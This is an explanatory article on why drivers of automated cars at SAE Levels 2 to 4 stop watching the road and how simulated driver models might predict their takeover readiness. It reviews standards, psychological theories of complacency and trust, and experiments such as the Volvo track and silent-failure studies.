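# Driver inattention in automated cars at SAE Levels 3 and 4, and the use of simulated drivers to predict it

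## Levels of driving automation and the human's remaining task

Driving automation is hardware and software that steer a car and control its speed for long stretches of a journey. ISO (2020), the international standards body, notes that most levels of automation require a person to carry out certain tasks while the automation runs, and that these tasks depend strongly on the level. At some levels the person must watch the road, while at others they need only be available when the car signals for help. When the automation works well for hours, drivers tend to stop watching and become slow to take back control. Some researchers who study how this happens build simulated drivers, which are computer models that predict what a human driver will attend to and do.

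In an invented but realistic handover, a car is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) under automated control while the person in the driver's seat watches a film, as the system permits. The sensors detect a crash blocking the lane 240 metres ahead, eight seconds away at that speed. The system cannot find its way around a crash scene, so it sounds an alert. One second after the alert, the driver looks up from the screen. At two seconds, the driver's hands are on the wheel, but the driver has not yet worked out what the alert is about. At 2.7 seconds, the driver brakes. The car has travelled 81 metres since the alert, and the remaining 159 metres are enough to slow down, check the mirror and change lane.

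That driver's takeover time is about average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds. The means of the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the same scene, a driver who needs seven seconds starts braking 30 metres from the wreck, too close for any ordinary car to stop from that speed. A real system would probably start slowing down by itself, which would help both drivers. Both received the same alert, which raises the question of whether the car could have predicted that the second driver would not be ready.

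### Who watches and who acts

The usual scale of driving automation comes from J3016, a standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. The current edition is SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). It describes Level 2 as support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". Level 3 is automated driving under defined conditions, in which a human has to drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. Level 4 also covers automated driving under defined conditions, but with "human driving [...] not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these one-line descriptors are not the definitions. The previous edition (2021) describes the roles at length, and the new descriptors divide the driving task in the same way.

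| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The car | The human, continually | The human, at once and perhaps with no warning |
| 3 | The car | The car | The human, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | The car | The car | The car; a human may take over but need not |

A Level 2 system recognises only some of the objects and events on the road, so the driver has to catch the rest. At Level 3 the system monitors both the road and its own limits, and the human becomes what SAE calls a fallback-ready user, who need not supervise but must be receptive. SAE illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having watched it. A Level 3 user should notice a tyre blow-out, because the car pulls hard to one side, but need not notice that the glass has dropped out of a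 door mirror. At Level 4 the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep.

SAE levels apply to features, not to whole cars. One car may offer Level 2 assistance on the highway, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, so the same person can have three different roles in one trip and may lose track of them. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE scale, and found a gap between the clarity it provides and what these groups understand. The features on sale also change. BMW used to offer a Level 3 system and now has a much cheaper hands-off Level 2 one, according to S&P Global Mobility (2026).

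The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. A Level 3 user who falls asleep therefore remains the fallback-ready user, although no longer receptive. The level specifies what the human should be doing, but the taxonomy leaves open whether the person in the seat is doing it or could do it in time.

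### The terms of a handover

Level 3 and 4 systems work only within their *permitted conditions*, which the standards call the operational design domain. These are the roads, speeds, weather and other limits for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as low-speed motorway traffic in fair weather with good lane markings. The boundary of these conditions is not always sharp. SAE gives the example of a Level 3 highway system that needs visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by using its digital map and following the car in front. A little later the lines fade for longer, and the system has to prompt the human to drive.

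That signal is the *takeover request*, which SAE calls a "request to intervene". In SAE's usage, only a Level 3 system can issue one. A Level 4 system may still prompt its passenger to drive, but safety does not depend on the passenger's response. According to the lay guide *Driving Automation Definitions*, you will need to drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety" at Level 3 and "in order to reach your destination" at Level 4.

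The *time budget* is the time between the request and the moment the car reaches the hazard or its own limit. In the motorway scene it is eight seconds. J3016 gives no figure for it, but describes a Level 3 system as one that keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request and makes the request early enough for the user to respond appropriately. How early that is depends on the user, which makes it hard to predict. J3016 is a vocabulary and imposes no requirements; legal duties around a handover come from elsewhere. Liang and colleagues use a classification in which a situation is highly urgent if the budget before a collision is eight seconds or less, and relaxed if it is fifteen seconds or more.

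The time budget has to exceed the *takeover time*, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. Some researchers instead measure to the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer the first deliberate input, which studies commonly define as a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. In the motorway scene, the two measures differ by 0.7 seconds. Their preference is reasonable because two studies they cite found that the time people need to get physically into position hardly changes from one scenario to another, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Hands on the wheel may therefore show little about whether the driver has understood the situation.

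Liang and colleagues then propose to set the budget for each handover as a sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The time budget should exceed the predicted takeover time by a generous but limited buffer. Their review suggests that outcomes improve once the budget exceeds the predicted takeover time but worsen again when it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm. This pattern is qualitative, and the review gives no formula for the best buffer. Still, it means that a manufacturer cannot avoid having to predict takeover time by always asking very early.

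If nobody takes over, the car may carry out a *fallback manoeuvre*, such as stopping in its lane or pulling onto the shoulder. A Level 4 system must always be able to bring the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition, but a Level 3 system need not. Some Level 3 systems can pull over only when there is a clear shoulder beside them, and SAE states that this does not make them Level 4. A Level 3 car may also stop in its lane with the hazard lamps on if the user never responds. SAE classifies this separately, as a "failure mitigation strategy", because it happens after the automated driving system has disengaged. Stopping in a lane of traffic still puts the people in the car and the driver behind at risk, so it is a poor substitute for a human who is ready to take over.

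### Planned and unplanned handovers

In a planned handover, the system can predict minutes in advance that a human will have to drive, so it can time its request. For example, if the route leaves the motorway at an exit marked on the map, the human must drive from that point.

An unplanned handover starts with an unexpected event. In one of SAE's examples, a radar sensor fails and a Level 3 system can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. It issues a takeover request and keeps driving at a lower speed for several seconds. In another, a system for traffic jams comes upon a crash scene and the user has to steer around it. The tyre blow-out is also an unplanned case, and the lurch of the car may be the only signal the user gets. Some handovers are neither clearly planned nor clearly unplanned. For example, a traffic-jam system has to hand back control when the jam clears, which will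 happen eventually, but at a time that no map shows.

A model that forecasts the driver's attention well enough for a motorway exit could still be of no use when a radar sensor fails, because the car uses the forecast differently. Before an exit, the car has time to observe the driver, wait for a natural pause in a film, and ask more than once, and the forecast helps it choose when to ask. When a radar sensor fails, the car cannot choose the moment, so it needs a forecast that it has kept up to date through hours in which nothing happens. It can use that forecast to decide how hard to brake before the driver acts, how insistent to make the alert, and whether to wait for the driver at all.

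### What counts as failure at each level

*Complacency* means watching an automated system less than its real failure rate and the consequences of failure warrant. *Over-trust*, the belief that the automation is more capable or reliable than it is, often causes it. Both terms suit Level 2 well, because the driver's job there is to watch and safety depends on the driver doing so. Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between supervised Level 2 systems and driverless Level 4 ones, and that drivers who overestimate their car's abilities then fail to see why they must keep paying attention.

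The term "driver inattention" also applies to one person at Level 4, the operator who sits in a test vehicle to supervise it. The vehicle is still Level 4 because its design determines the level, and SAE calls it incorrect to reclassify it as Level 2 merely because a test driver is supervising. The operator's job is to watch, although the level alone would suggest that the operator is a passenger. The job takes skill, and SAE's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) sets out an examination for it. An operator who looks at a phone is failing at an assigned task, as a Level 2 driver would be.

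A Level 3 driver may look away from the road. The driver in the motorway scene who was watching a film and needed seven seconds to brake was therefore using the system as intended, and should not be blamed for complacency. The driver lacked *readiness*, the capacity at a given moment to resume control safely within the time budget. Readiness requires more than the receptivity in SAE's definition of the fallback-ready user. A person deep in a film may be receptive enough to hear the alert at once and still need longer than eight seconds to make sense of the road.

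SAE recommends monitoring the user at Levels 2 and 3 to counter misuse, "including over-reliance due to complacency". A Level 3 user who goes to sleep, or puts on headphones that drown out the alert, does rely on the system more than its design allows. But this user has failed to stay reachable, and a study that counts glances at the road will not measure that failure.

A Level 4 passenger is never required to respond to the system. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes this level as "system drives, you ride". SAE sees little use for monitoring the user above Level 3 because, it argues, the system can always bring itself to a safe stop. That protects a passenger who sleeps through the prompt at the end of the motorway, but not one who wakes up, takes the wheel and drives badly. SAE partly addresses this risk elsewhere by letting a Level 4 system delay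 a handover that the human has asked for. In a tight curve, for example, the system may release control only gradually, as the person's steering shows that they are fully back in the task. A Level 3 system must disengage as soon as the user asks. Readiness therefore matters at Level 4 too, wherever the permitted conditions end before the journey does, even though the user has no duty to be ready.

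### Detecting a state and simulating what follows

A driver is ready at a given moment if the time they would need to resume safe control, *T*, is no greater than the time budget, *B*. *Modeling driver-vehicle interaction in automated driving* (Dargahi Nobari, Albers and colleagues, 2022) discusses a similar quantity from earlier work, "driver availability", which records at each time step whether the driver has enough time to take over. It also describes a stabilisation period after the driver intervenes, during which they control the car less well than usual. *T* therefore has to be longer than the takeover time, because a driver who brakes at 2.7 seconds has only begun to resume safe control.

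The car can often estimate *B* from its speed and its distance to the hazard. *T* is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe it until the handover has happened.

A *driver monitoring system* detects the driver's present state and labels it, for example as "distracted" or "drowsy". One system that Dargahi Nobari and colleagues describe uses eye tracking and facial features to measure distraction, and the openness of the eyelids to measure sleepiness, then passes the readings to a classifier. Another uses colour and depth cameras to follow the driver's body pose. Dargahi Nobari and colleagues caution that measurements of behaviour cannot fully reveal a mental state. This matters for *T* because two people with their eyes on the same screen can look identical to a camera, even if one has been half following the traffic and the other has forgotten about it.

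A simulated driver produces a sequence of events rather than a label. Starting from the footage, it might predict that the driver will look up after one second, notice the stopped cars after three and brake after four. This gives an estimate of *T* before any takeover request goes out. The two methods can be used together, because the monitoring system can supply the starting point that a simulation needs. But a study showing that cameras recognise distraction accurately is not evidence that the system can predict how long the distracted driver will take to respond.

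Prediction models come in three kinds. Some researchers build the model from psychological theory, for instance in ACT-R, a general computer model of the mind in which separate modules for vision, memory and movement pass information to a central system that selects the next action. Others train a statistical model on recordings of many drivers to find patterns in gaze, posture or traffic that precede a slow takeover. A *personal model* can start from either theory or recordings, but researchers fit its parameters to one individual because they expect experience, cognitive capacity and risk tolerance to make each person's takeover different.

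## Theories of why people stop watching reliable automation

Decades before cars could steer themselves, psychologists studied people who supervise machines, mostly in process plants and aircraft cockpits. They broadly agree that people are poor at watching reliable automation, but disagree about the cause. The cause affects what a simulated driver must keep track of, which is time spent watching if attention fades with time, or what the individual driver has seen the car do if attention depends on trust.

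### Watching for rare events

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how engineers who regard the operator of a process plant as unreliable automate every task they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. The engineers installed the system because it does the job better than the operator, yet they rely on the operator to check that it is working.

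Bainbridge expected operators to monitor automation badly. Citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, she wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Operators also stop checking a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to log readings may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Their manual skill also decays, especially their sense of how hard and how soon to act. This loss does the most harm during takeovers, which tend to come when something has gone wrong and the process needs an unusually skilled operator.

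In cars, this means improving a Level 2 system can make its driver a worse backup, because fewer failures give the driver less reason to watch the road and less practice at recovering. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. A plant can send its operators to train in a simulator, but a carmaker has much less power to make its buyers train.

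Psychologists call the decline in detection during a long watch the *vigilance decrement*. In a typical laboratory test, according to Grier and colleagues (2003), only 2% to 5% of the events on the display are signals the observer must detect, and in real work the proportion may be even lower. Drivers on a motorway have more to look at than observers watching a laboratory display, so the half-hour figure applies only loosely to driving.

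Grier and colleagues argue that monitoring takes effort, contrary to the traditional view that it is tedious but undemanding. In this overload explanation, observers use up their attention faster than it recovers, and a rest should restore it. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, offer an underload explanation, in which a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit a light workload. A driver who has had almost nothing to do for an hour would then have less attention available when a lorry swerves than if they had been steering by hand, even if they were well rested.

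### Trust and competing tasks

Changes in trust may explain why someone watches the car closely in the first week and hardly at all in the third month. Fatigue and boredom do not easily explain this, because they build up within a drive. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes two ways of relying on automation wrongly. *Misuse* is relying on it where its critical assumptions do not hold, and *disuse* is rejecting capabilities that it has. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance when the automation is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for them to understand it completely. Most drivers could not inspect their car's software, so they go by trust formed from experience and from what they have heard.

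The aim is then to match trust to capability. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes trust in automated driving as calibrated when it corresponds exactly to what the system can do and how it actually performs, and adds that there is little research on how people reach that point. Trust that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular stretch of road. A driver who has learned that the car copes with nearly all motorway driving may trust it just as much in roadworks, where it often fails.

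If trust determines how closely drivers watch the car, a driver who sees it make a mistake should watch more closely afterwards, and two people with identical cars but different histories should watch differently. Lee and See note that reliance is often graded rather than all or nothing, and a driver may look up every two seconds or every twenty.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automation for a person's attention and draw it away from the automation. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), the automation's reliability affected how well people monitored it only when they also had manual tasks. A driver with nothing else to do should therefore keep watching even a trusted car fairly well, but should monitor it less well after picking up a phone.

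### Losing track of the situation

A driver may also look at the road and fail to take it in. Endsley's theory of being *out of the loop* concerns situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system to help with it. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because people had shifted from actively working things out to passively receiving the results.

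Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, distinguish this loss of awareness from lapses of vigilance, over-trust and the decay of manual skill, all of which can follow when automation takes a person out of direct control. In one of their examples, an engine on a Boeing 747 gradually lost power over the Pacific, and the pilot did not notice because the autopilot compensated. When the autopilot could no longer cope, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can camouflage a developing failure. Similarly, a car that steers steadily against the pull of a soft tyre could keep its driver from noticing the fault.

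Bainbridge also explained why an operator cannot regain an understanding of the process at a glance. Operators keep in mind the results of predictions and decisions they have already made about the process, rather than raw readings, and these take time to build up. Some operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas a driver may have eight seconds to respond to a takeover request.

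On this theory, a driver who has been watching the road should still take over less well than one who has been steering. The theory also applies to a Level 3 driver who was allowed to watch a film, because drivers can lose awareness without neglecting any duty. Bainbridge concluded that when a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the automatic response has to be reliable. She also concluded that engineers should not build the process if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

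### When looking rarely is correct

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that researchers had been inferring complacency from missed failures, which do not prove it. A person with several things to monitor can look at only one at a time, and the best strategy is to look at each as often as its behaviour warrants. Somebody who follows that strategy will rarely look at a system that rarely fails, and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it does. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate of looking and show that the person looked less often than that. Moray later called people who look at the optimal rate "eutectic" and those who look more often than necessary "sceptical".

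The objection also concerns blame. *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki as writing that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when the fault may lie in poor design. An investigator who knows a crash happened can easily conclude that the driver should have been looking at that moment.

One reply is that the standard of proof is too high to be useful. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation-safety reference work, says that the optimal sampling rate is very difficult to define rigorously for someone supervising a real system. But without a defined optimum, nobody can show that an operator who missed a failure was sampling correctly, either. Another reply draws on a 1993 experiment in which May and colleagues found that people detected failures less well than under manual control even when the automation was unreliable. Correct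 sampling does not easily explain that result, because an operator who sampled correctly would check unreliable automation often.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to work out how often people should check automation. In their flight simulation, people steered with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while an automated system corrected faults on four engine gauges. They had to catch any fault the system left uncorrected. The reliable version of the system corrected 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block, and the unreliable version corrected nine. Bagheri and Jamieson measured how performance on each task depended on how often people looked at it, then calculated the pattern of looking that would give the best overall performance. In that pattern, people would look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, however reliable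 the automation was.

Bagheri and Jamieson compared this with eye-tracking data from 24 people. Those who had constantly reliable automation looked at the gauges less than the other groups did, and their pattern of looking was significantly worse than the optimum. By the eighth of twelve blocks, however, they were monitoring about as efficiently as the others. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which should have grown with exposure. Each person used the system for only two hours, so the experiment is weak evidence about how someone behaves after owning a car for a year.

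Their optimum also depends on how they scored misses. They used the share of failures that a person missed, so missing both failures in a reliable block counted as much as missing all seven in an unreliable one. This largely removes reliability from the calculation. If each missed failure carried a fixed penalty, as each crash does on the road, the optimum would be to look at the reliable system less often, and some of the people who seemed to look too little might have been looking often enough.

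### A worked example with clean trips

A simple calculation shows how far Moray and Inagaki's argument can go. Suppose that a Level 2 car has a fixed but unknown chance *p* of failing on any given trip. The driver starts with no idea what *p* is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For a given *p*, the probability of *n* trips in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long clean run is improbable if *p* is high, so each clean trip shifts the driver's belief towards lower values. The expected chance of failure on the next trip is the average of *p*, weighted by these probabilities:

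∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that a missed failure costs 1,000 times the effort of watching for one trip, and that a driver who watches always prevents the harm.

| Clean trips so far | Estimated chance of failure on the next trip | Expected cost of not watching (effort of watching = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 12 (about 8%) | 83 |
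| 100 | 1 in 102 (about 1%) | 9.8 |
| 998 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 5,002 | 0.2 |

Watching stops being worth the effort after about 1,000 trips without a failure, or about 16 months at two trips a day. If the car really fails once in 5,000 trips, a driver who stops watching at that point thinks it fails five times as often as it does, and so does not over-trust it. On these figures, the driver is not complacent either, because the real failure rate and the assumed cost do not justify the effort.

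Sound reasoning can also lead to over-trust. If the car fails once in 500 trips, watching is worth twice the effort, so the driver should keep watching. But about one driver in seven would get through 998 trips in that car without a failure. Those drivers would reason correctly from a lucky run of trips and stop watching.

How long watching stays worthwhile depends heavily on how large the harm from a missed failure is compared with the effort of watching. If the harm is 100,000 times greater, a reasonable figure for a fatal crash, watching is worthwhile for about 100,000 trips without a failure, or 137 years of commuting. A driver who thinks the harm is only 1,000 times greater stops watching far too early, and so is complacent without over-trusting the car, whose reliability they judge correctly. Drivers could easily make this mistake, because they may leave out the harm to people in other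 cars. Watching is worthwhile for fewer trips if it doesn't always prevent the harm. If it works only half the time, the 1,000-times estimate makes it worthwhile for about 500 trips.

A software update changes the calculation because the earlier trips tested different software. Suppose the driver counts each old trip as only a tenth of a new one. A thousand clean trips then count as 100, the estimated risk goes back up to about 1%, and the expected benefit of watching rises nearly tenfold. A driver who does not know about the update has no reason to start watching again. The same reasoning applies when the car is unchanged but the route is new.

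The driver in this example gives every past trip equal weight, but real people may learn differently. In error correction, a common model in psychology, each new outcome moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards that outcome. With a fraction of 5% and a starting estimate of one half, the estimate after *n* clean trips is 0.5 × 0.95ⁿ. It drops below 1 in 1,000 after 122 trips, when the driver in the example still puts the chance at 1 in 124.

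The two drivers also respond differently to a failure that comes just after they have stopped watching. The counting driver's estimate doubles to 1 in 500 and takes about another 1,000 trips without a failure to return to 1 in 1,000. The error-correcting driver's estimate rises to about 1 in 20 but falls below 1 in 1,000 after 77 such trips. A personal model would therefore need to capture how someone learns from trips as well as how many trips they have made.

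*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulates a person monitoring an automated system with a connectionist network, which is made of simple linked units. The model reproduces the decline in monitoring, the effect of varying the automation's reliability, and the benefit of occasionally handing control back to the operator. Researchers already knew of these effects, so reproducing them is a weaker test of the model than predicting new ones.

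### Predictions on which the theories differ

One test is to give a driver a light task, such as a conversation, during a long and uneventful Level 2 drive. The driver's attention to the road should improve if underload is the problem, but get worse if overload is, because the conversation would use mental resources that are already low. Parasuraman and Manzey's account implies that a conversation should do less harm than a phone screen, which draws the driver's eyes away from the road.

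Researchers can distinguish fatigue from trust by checking whether a driver's attention recovers after rest. A night's sleep should restore attention lost to fatigue, but it shouldn't change the driver's trust, because it gives them no new information about the car. A driver who watches the road as little at the start of Tuesday's commute as at the end of Monday's has probably learned to rely on the automation.

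Researchers could also raise the stakes while keeping the car's reliability the same, for instance by adding workers beside the lane. A driver who samples correctly will look more often. If looking depends only on trust in the car, it should not change. If Bainbridge is right about the half-hour limit, a driver who has already watched for an hour will be unable to keep up the extra attention.

Under both the out-of-the-loop theory and the underload explanation, a driver can watch the road throughout and still take over badly. The theories differ on what the driver knows when the takeover request comes. An out-of-the-loop driver would not know whether there is a car in the next lane, while a driver whose capacity has shrunk might know but struggle to brake, steer and check the mirror at once. Eye-tracking cannot distinguish between these two drivers, but a method used by Kaber and Endsley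 could help. They froze a simulation at random moments and asked people what was happening and what would happen next.

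## Experiments on attention while the car drives

In most experiments on attention to automation, a person supervises a machine that seldom fails, and researchers count the failures the person misses. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two such experiments with 40 people, who each spent four 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation on a desktop computer. In the main task, as in Bagheri and Jamieson's later study, people had to do manual work and catch any malfunction that an automated routine missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, either high or low, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine caught a constant share were missing far more of its failures than the others were.

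Since the constant condition included consistently poor automation as well as consistently good automation, predictability seems to have reduced people's attention at least as much as quality did. Production cars are closer to the constant condition, at least between software updates. But people with no manual tasks monitored well in either condition, so a Level 2 driver who puts the phone away may monitor well too.

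Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, put people in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes, where their only task was to watch for hazards. Over the drive, their detection rate dropped steeply and their reactions slowed. They rated the work as demanding and stressful. They caught 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

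The two results probably differ because the tasks do. Greenlee's student participants had to distinguish cars that had stopped safely at an intersection from cars that had stopped dangerously, partly in the driver's lane, according to the radio station KTTZ. That takes a fresh judgement at every intersection, whereas a malfunction on a gauge may be obvious to anyone who looks. In a second experiment, people's response to hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019). The researchers blamed the task's high demands on attention, which favours the overload explanation of the vigilance decrement. The finding is less relevant to an empty motorway at night, where a driver may have hardly anything to judge.

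Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) got a more reassuring result in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*. They gave people visual side tasks of various lengths, then showed them a road scene and asked them to press a hand-held button if they saw a hazard. People who had looked away for longer were no slower to notice an imminent hazard, and no more likely to miss it. Glaser and colleagues suggest that a danger straight ahead captures attention automatically. If so, drivers should mainly miss ambiguous hazards like the ones Greenlee used. The button press also didn't require people to decide whether the car would deal with the hazard by itself, as a supervising driver must.

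### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested that decision on a track in Sweden. They recruited 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automation, and sat them in a Volvo that steered itself behind a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either a filled rubbish bag or a stationary balloon car, and left the driver about three seconds to respond. Drivers could also have glimpsed the object in a curve 14 seconds before they reached it.

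| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short and general | None | 6 steered away; the car braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual on the duty to supervise | To watch the road | 5 hit the bag |
| 3 | 60 | A 30-minute class on the car's limitations | To watch the road and, for half the drivers, to hold the wheel | 16 hit the bag or the balloon car |

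Within half an hour, 11 of the 30 drivers in the first experiment had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, although they knew they were supposed to supervise. One driver looked at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor warned the driver, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed. All five who hit the bag in the second experiment had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. One of them said, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." On a seven-point scale of trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, the drivers who crashed averaged 6.2 and the others 3.8.

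Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the videos of these 76 drivers to time when each one showed surprise, took hold of the wheel, steered and braked. The drivers who crashed generally reacted later at every step, and some never touched the wheel. Only drivers with high trust crashed, and 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

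The five drivers in the second experiment were looking at the road when they needed to steer, but they did not expect to have to do anything. A camera that checks for eyes on the road would not have flagged them. Readiness therefore depends partly on what the driver believes the car will do next, so a simulated driver needs to represent that belief separately from where the driver is looking.

The crashes have possible explanations other than over-trust. Drivers rated their trust after the event, when those who had just hit a bag had a motive to say that they had trusted the car. Some may have looked at the object without registering it. Six of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment said they had not noticed it before the car in front swerved, although they had looked at it earlier. Poor coordination between eyes and hands may also have contributed. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off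 Level 2 driving* explains that steering normally links the two, and its introduction cites an experiment in which drivers looked further ahead under automatic steering but drove less stably after taking over. Still, the drivers' own accounts and their late surprise in the videos make mistaken expectation the most likely main cause.

Gaze gave some indication of who would crash. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) analysed the whole drive for 54 of the participants and found three warning signs: looking at the road too little, staring fixedly at the centre of it, and responding slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined all three classified the drivers who crashed very well, but it still needs testing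 on other people because the patterns came from these same drivers. Simpler monitors would count the second sign, a fixed stare at the road, as good behaviour.

### Failures without a warning

The Volvo drivers met a limitation that their instructions had described, at least in general terms. In a *silent failure*, the system no longer works as designed and gives no signal. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, studied silent failures of adaptive cruise control, which brakes to keep its distance from the car in front. In a moving simulator, 49 drivers followed a van at 100 km/h for about 25 minutes with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed, so they had to brake themselves whenever the van did. They then drove another 25 minutes with the adaptive version. The van braked six times in each drive, and the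 adaptive system did not respond the third and sixth times.

Drivers braked significantly later when the adaptive system failed than they had with ordinary cruise control. They reacted faster to its second failure than to its first. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine of the 49 drivers reported no failure, while 27 said they were alerted when the car did not brake as they expected. Everyone drove with ordinary cruise control first, because a failure of the adaptive system might have changed how they behaved with ordinary cruise control. This order makes it harder to separate the effect of the system from fatigue, though practice with the braking van should have helped drivers in the second drive.

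Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues considered two explanations for the delay. Drivers may expect the car to brake and react only once the van looms larger than it would if the system were working. Alternatively, supervising may lower their arousal, so the same looming takes longer to trigger a response. Both could account for the average delay. The first resembles what Victor's drivers reported, but the second fitted the spread of reaction times better.

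*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and Sheppard, 2020) found that, when automated steering failed, how quickly people responded and how they corrected the car depended on the severity of the failure and on their mental load. A figure for the response to a silent failure therefore means little without a description of the fault. These experiments apply mostly to Level 2 drivers and operators of Level 4 test vehicles, since a Level 3 user may rely on a takeover request in most cases.

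### Measuring trust from the eyes

Carmakers cannot keep giving drivers questionnaires about trust, so researchers have looked for signs of trust that sensors can detect. In *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019) recorded where people looked and their skin conductance, which rises with arousal. People who reported more trust watched the road less, paid more attention to a side task and had lower skin conductance. The two measures together predicted reported trust better than either alone.

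*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found a similar pattern in the order in which people look at things. While the car drove, people with higher trust looked at a tablet sooner and took longer to check the central mirror. However, trust accounted for only about 16% of the variation in one measure of looking at the tablet during automated driving. A monitor that inferred a person's trust from that measure would often be wrong, because people also look at a tablet when the video is good or the road is dull.

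Both experiments gave people something other than the road to look at. Without a side task, someone who trusts the car completely may keep looking ahead because they have nothing better to do, as some of Victor's drivers seem to have done. Skin conductance might help distinguish a relaxed stare from an alert one, but testing this would require an experiment in which drivers have no tablet.

The questionnaires used to check gaze measures also have weaknesses. A single rating at the end of a drive cannot show when trust rose or fell. In the experiment described in *How Can I Trust You?*, drivers watched YouTube videos in a Level 3 simulator and rated their trust aloud eight times per drive, so their trust can be compared before and after each failure. However, the repeated questions may make drivers question whether they should trust the car.

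### The same drivers over several days

A single session can show a driver's first loss of attention, but not whether inattention becomes a habit. Large, Burnett and colleagues invited 49 people to make the same simulated commute on five consecutive days (*A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*). Each trip lasted about half an hour and included roughly 20 minutes of Level 3 driving on a dual carriageway. Participants brought whatever they would want to use in such a car, and more than 80% used their phones.

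The drivers spent about a third of the automated period looking at the road on Monday, but less than 20% by Friday. Their trust started at 5.4 on a seven-point scale and generally rose during the week. Because they looked at the road less, the drivers had seen less of the traffic when a takeover request came on Friday, although at Level 3 this drop is not complacency.

On Thursday, simulated bad weather forced an emergency handover with only ten seconds' notice, but drivers' trust in the car did not fall afterwards. Large and colleagues found this notable, but the drivers' response may have been reasonable. The car had warned them that they might need to take over, and it alerted them in time when they did, so they had little reason to doubt that it would do so again.

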